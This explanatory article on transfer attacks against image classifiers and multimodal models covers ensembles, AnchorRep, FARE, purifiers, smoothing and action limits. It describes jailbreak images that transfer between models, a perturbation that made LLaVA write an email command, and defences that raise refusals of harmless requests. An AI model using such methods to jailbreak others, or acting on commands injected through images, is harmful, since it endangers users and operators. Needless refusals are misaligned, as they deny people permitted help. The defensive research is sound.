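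Suppose the ensemble contains models A and B. The developer perturbs a photograph of a bicycle until one of A's internal layers represents it much like a photograph of a motorcycle. The altered image carries patterns that A associates with motorcycles, although a person still sees a bicycle. The developer then trains B on this image with the label "bicycle", so B learns not to rely on the patterns that mislead A. The developer trains A in the same way on images that mislead B.

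*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) defines each model's loss as the sum of its errors on the images that mislead the other models in the ensemble. The original formula also included the ordinary classification loss, but the practical version omits it. That is reasonable because the altered images already carry their visible, correct labels.

TRS, a later ensemble method, penalizes members whose gradients align and makes each member's loss smoother. Smoothness matters because two gradients can be perpendicular at the original image but aligned a short distance away.

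Giving the members of an ensemble different weaknesses protects it from an attacker who has a copy of only one member, but helps much less if the attacker has surrogates for all of them. Suppose k models have perpendicular gradients of equal length. An attack that follows one model's gradient has no first-order effect on the others. An attack that follows the sum of the gradients has 1/√k of the effect on each model that an attack on that model alone would have. With three models that is 58%, so a perturbation budget 1.7 times as large makes up for the weaker effect. With eight models the attacker needs 2.8 times the budget, and the defender has to run all eight.

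Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke eight models at once, which suggests that joint attacks can be even easier in practice. But those models had not been trained to fail in different ways, so the result only suggests a possible risk for ensembles that have been.

### Pushing representations apart

If attacks transfer because models represent inputs in similar ways, a developer could defend a model by making its representations differ from those of public models. Wertheizer and colleagues built the defence AnchorRep on this idea. They tested it on five language models, and nobody has yet shown that it works for images.

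For each model, they chose another model as an anchor and trained a small add-on that lowers the CKA between the two models' middle-layer representations, usually of harmful requests. Other parts of the training objective steer those representations towards refusal and keep the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. Training used 30 harmful requests, included no attacks, and took 15–30 minutes on one graphics processor.

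The researchers then tried attacks computed on 19 other models. The table also gives the percentage-point change in how often each model refused harmless requests.

| Defended model | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 1.1% | −7.7 |
| Mistral | 1.0% | +4.1 |
| Vicuna | 0.0% | +6.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0.4% | +6.2 |
| Phi-3 | 0.0% | −1.0 |

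The largest improvement was on Mistral, where about 36% of attacks had succeeded before. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 1.5 points. Some answers counted as safe were fluent replies to the harmful request that contained nothing usable, so the success rates depend partly on the judgement of the people who checked the answers.

An experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the explanation. Without the term that pushes representations apart, none of the transferred attacks on Mistral succeeded, although CKA with the anchor on harmful requests was 0.576. With the term, CKA fell to 0.277 and about 1% of the attacks succeeded. Training towards refusal therefore seems to have been enough to stop the attacks. The term did make the model more useful, because refusals of harmless requests rose by only 4.1 points with it, compared with 32.4 points without it.

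Even that benefit depended on careful tuning of the push's strength. The push raised refusals of harmless requests by 76.4 points at about a quarter of the chosen strength, and by 49.0 points at twice the chosen strength. The paper's correlations give little further support, because higher similarity went with more transfer only within model families, and every reported version uses an anchor from a different family.

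Wertheizer and colleagues also ran five established attacks directly on the defended models. Success rates fell in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, and rose in none. But attacks that altered the input vectors still succeeded 40–88% of the time on the two largest models. This matters for any multimodal version, because images also reach the language model as vectors that need not match any word. None of the five attacks was designed specifically to attack AnchorRep, so a fully adaptive attack might do better.

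### Misaligned interfaces as protection

Gupta and colleagues suggest that a defence may already exist in many multimodal models. If different projectors turn the same image into unrelated vectors, a jailbreak image computed on one model will usually fail on another. Developers could then protect their models from transferred attacks by keeping their projectors different from public ones.

The evidence that changing the projector could protect a model from transferred attacks comes mainly from Schaeffer and colleagues, whose adversarial images failed on a model with an extra stage of projector training. Nobody seems to have tested such a change as a deliberate defence. Shuffling the projector's output and rearranging the language model to match would not help, because every image attack would still work. The new projector has to respond differently to perturbed images, and developers have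 no theory for predicting which training changes will achieve that.

One objection to the proposal is that it fails against attacks computed on close relatives of the deployed model. Jailbreak images and soft prompts both transferred, at least partially, between closely related models. Many companies adapt public models for their own products, so an attacker may be able to download a close relative. Another objection is that a different projector doesn't protect against a direct attack. Every image in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments jailbroke the model it was computed on, so the defence would stop working as soon as someone leaked or published the weights.

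The proposal also protects against only some attacks. Perturbations computed on CLIP's encoder spoiled the captions of both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which pass visual features to their language models in quite different ways, so an unusual projector does little to prevent false descriptions.

### Conflicting advice

FARE is useful because it stays close to CLIP and fits into existing products. Even so, attacks computed on CLIP succeeded 0.0% of the time against a model with FARE at 4/255. On the similarity account, those attacks should have succeeded easily, and developers should move away from public models. Closeness on ordinary photographs evidently did not make the two encoders share weaknesses, so a developer who gave up FARE to move further from CLIP might lose protection for no benefit.

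Adversarial training also makes models less diverse, because training on perturbed images leaves each model dependent on the visible parts of objects. If most companies adopt robust versions of CLIP's encoder, each product will be harder to attack, but one successful perturbation may work on many of them. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers treat diversity as a separate goal. They propose training robust models to have different sensitivity maps, but they did not build such a defence. It might reduce accuracy, because a model prevented from using the same visible parts as its competitors has less information to use.

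Publishing a robust model protects the products that adopt it, but can also help attackers fool products that do not. When Mei and colleagues replaced ordinary CLIP with the robust FARE as the surrogate in an attack on ALBEF, the attack's success rate on one retrieval task rose from 16.6% to 35.4%. Wang and colleagues found a larger effect among classifiers, using perturbations of up to 16/255. Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time, while those made with a robust classifier fooled the same three 78.3% of the time.

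### Two filters with related weaknesses

Many systems screen images with more than one filter, on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how often attacks transfer between the filters.

Suppose that a marketplace uses two filters, each of which misses 10% of adversarial photographs. Out of 1,000 such photographs, the first filter lets 100 through. If the filters fail independently, the second filter misses 10 of those, and 1% of the attacks reach the model. But if 60% of what passes the first filter also passes the second, 60 photographs get through, or 6%. In general,

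P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Both cases are consistent with a 10% miss rate for each filter. Those rates show only that between 0% and 10% of attacks get past both filters. A good theory of transfer could narrow that range by using the filters' design to predict how often attacks that pass the first filter also pass the second. Without one, the marketplace has to measure this by collecting attacks that passed the first filter and trying them on the second.

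The measurement can change which filter to buy. A third filter might miss 15% of all attacks but only 20% of those that pass the first. Together, the first and third filters would let through 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of attacks. The third filter would therefore be a better addition to the first than the second filter, which misses 10% of all attacks, even though the third is the weakest of the three on its own.

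The conditional rate is uncertain when few attacks pass the first filter. If 100 attacks pass it and 60 of them also pass the second, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If the marketplace started with only 100 attacks, about 10 would pass the first filter, and the standard error would be about 15 points.

The result also holds only for the attacks in the sample. In the 2026 study, attacks rarely transferred from one guardrail to another, which would suggest a low conditional rate. But an attacker who knows that a system has two filters can compute one perturbation against surrogates for both.

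### Low transfer and robustness

When developers test a model with a few transfer attacks, the success rate they measure is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because the attacker can choose a better surrogate or method. So the model may not be robust even if nearly all of the developers' attacks fail.

For example, a company that tested the LLaVA model with FARE using perturbations from ordinary CLIP at 16/255 would see a success rate of 0.4%. With TeCoA as the surrogate and the same victim and budget, the rate would be 34.6%, the same as for a direct attack.

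The attack method matters as much as the surrogate. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the simplest attack fooled other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time, while the best specialized method fooled them 71.9% of the time. A developer who knew why perturbations transfer could identify the most dangerous surrogates and methods, and the failure of one of those attacks would then be informative about the defence.

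Transfer can also be low because two models are fragile in different ways, as in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with altered digits. A model is robust only if no perturbation within the budget works on it, regardless of who computed the perturbation or on which surrogate.

### Adaptive tests and close relatives

A stricter test is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. Such attacks have repeatedly lowered estimates of robustness, notably for purifiers, which clean an image before the model receives it. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, and others add noise and then regenerate the image with a diffusion model.

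Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers in front of the same image classifier at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone succeeded 16.5% of the time on average. The average rose to 79.5% when the researchers computed the perturbations through a simplified diffusion purifier that was not one of the eight. A system that picked one of the eight at random for each image would have the same expected failure rate of 79.5%.

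The choice of substitute again made a large difference. Against DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, the attack succeeded 63.6% of the time with the simplified diffusion purifier as the substitute and 7.4% with a simple blur. In all these tests, the attacker also had the victim's own classifier. A company that kept both its purifier and its classifier secret would be harder to attack, but the tests do not show how much harder.

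Other defences also did worse against stronger attacks. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on one collection of photographs, the FARE version of LLaVA had a caption score of 48.6 under a single attack and 17.9 under a combination of attacks. Earlier work had found that a model gave better answers when its prompt warned of possible perturbations. When Malik and colleagues repeated this with the stronger attack, the warning helped an undefended LLaVA very little.

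Adaptive tests need no theory of transfer, because the tester attacks the deployed model itself. Transfer tests are still useful for estimating the risk from outsiders who lack the weights. Their surrogates should include:

- the public model from which the developers built the product, and earlier versions of the product itself;
- public models that contain the same encoder, even if their language models differ;
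- robust encoders with the same ancestor as the product's encoder;
- groups of these models, attacked together.

Developers should report the result for the most dangerous surrogate as well as the average, because the average can hide most of the risk, as it did in Mamede and colleagues' deepfake study.

### A guarantee for small perturbations

Certified smoothing protects against every perturbation up to a certain length, so it makes no difference which surrogate the attacker used. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, asks the model to classify them and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, no perturbation shorter than

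R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The guarantee is small for large images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 and a probability of 0.9 gives R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A photograph in LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 colour values, so a perturbation that changes each of them by 4/255 has a length of

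(4/255) × √338,688 ≈ 9.1,

or about 28 times as much. To cover it at the same probability, σ would have to be about 7.1, and noise of that strength would leave nothing of the picture.

Each answer also takes a lot of computation. Even if all the copies get the same answer, it takes at least 66 of them to show with 99.9% confidence that the answer's true probability is 0.9 or more, and each copy requires a complete run of the model. With free text, the vote may also have no winner, because two correct captions rarely match word for word. Smoothing is more practical for a question with fixed answers, such as whether a photograph shows violence.

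Malik and colleagues tried the less computationally demanding option of adding noise without a vote or a guarantee. The noise helped an undefended LLaVA recover, even when the attacker allowed for random noise in computing the perturbation. They state that it does not help against a fully informed adaptive attacker, and they recommend it as a practical defence only when the attacker lacks that knowledge.

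### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Since none of these defences stops every attack, developers also have to plan for a model that misreads an image. One of the sentences that Schlarmann and colleagues forced LLaVA to write was a command to an email program. The command was only text in their experiment, but a product that carries out such commands automatically could have sent an email in response to a photograph.

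Developers can prevent an adversarial image from triggering harmful actions without knowing why the perturbation worked. A model that only describes photographs from strangers doesn't need the ability to send messages, spend money or change accounts. If a model does need one of these abilities, the system can require a person to confirm any action that follows from an image, or can accept commands only from the user's own text.

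A false description can still do harm, but the marketplace can limit that harm by comparing the model's answer with information that does not come from the image. If the seller listed a bicycle and the model writes "motorcycle", the system can hold the listing for a person to check. This comparison would miss an attacker who also lies in the listing, so the marketplace could also have people inspect a random sample of accepted photographs. These measures take time and make the product less convenient, but their protection does not depend on which surrogate the attacker used.
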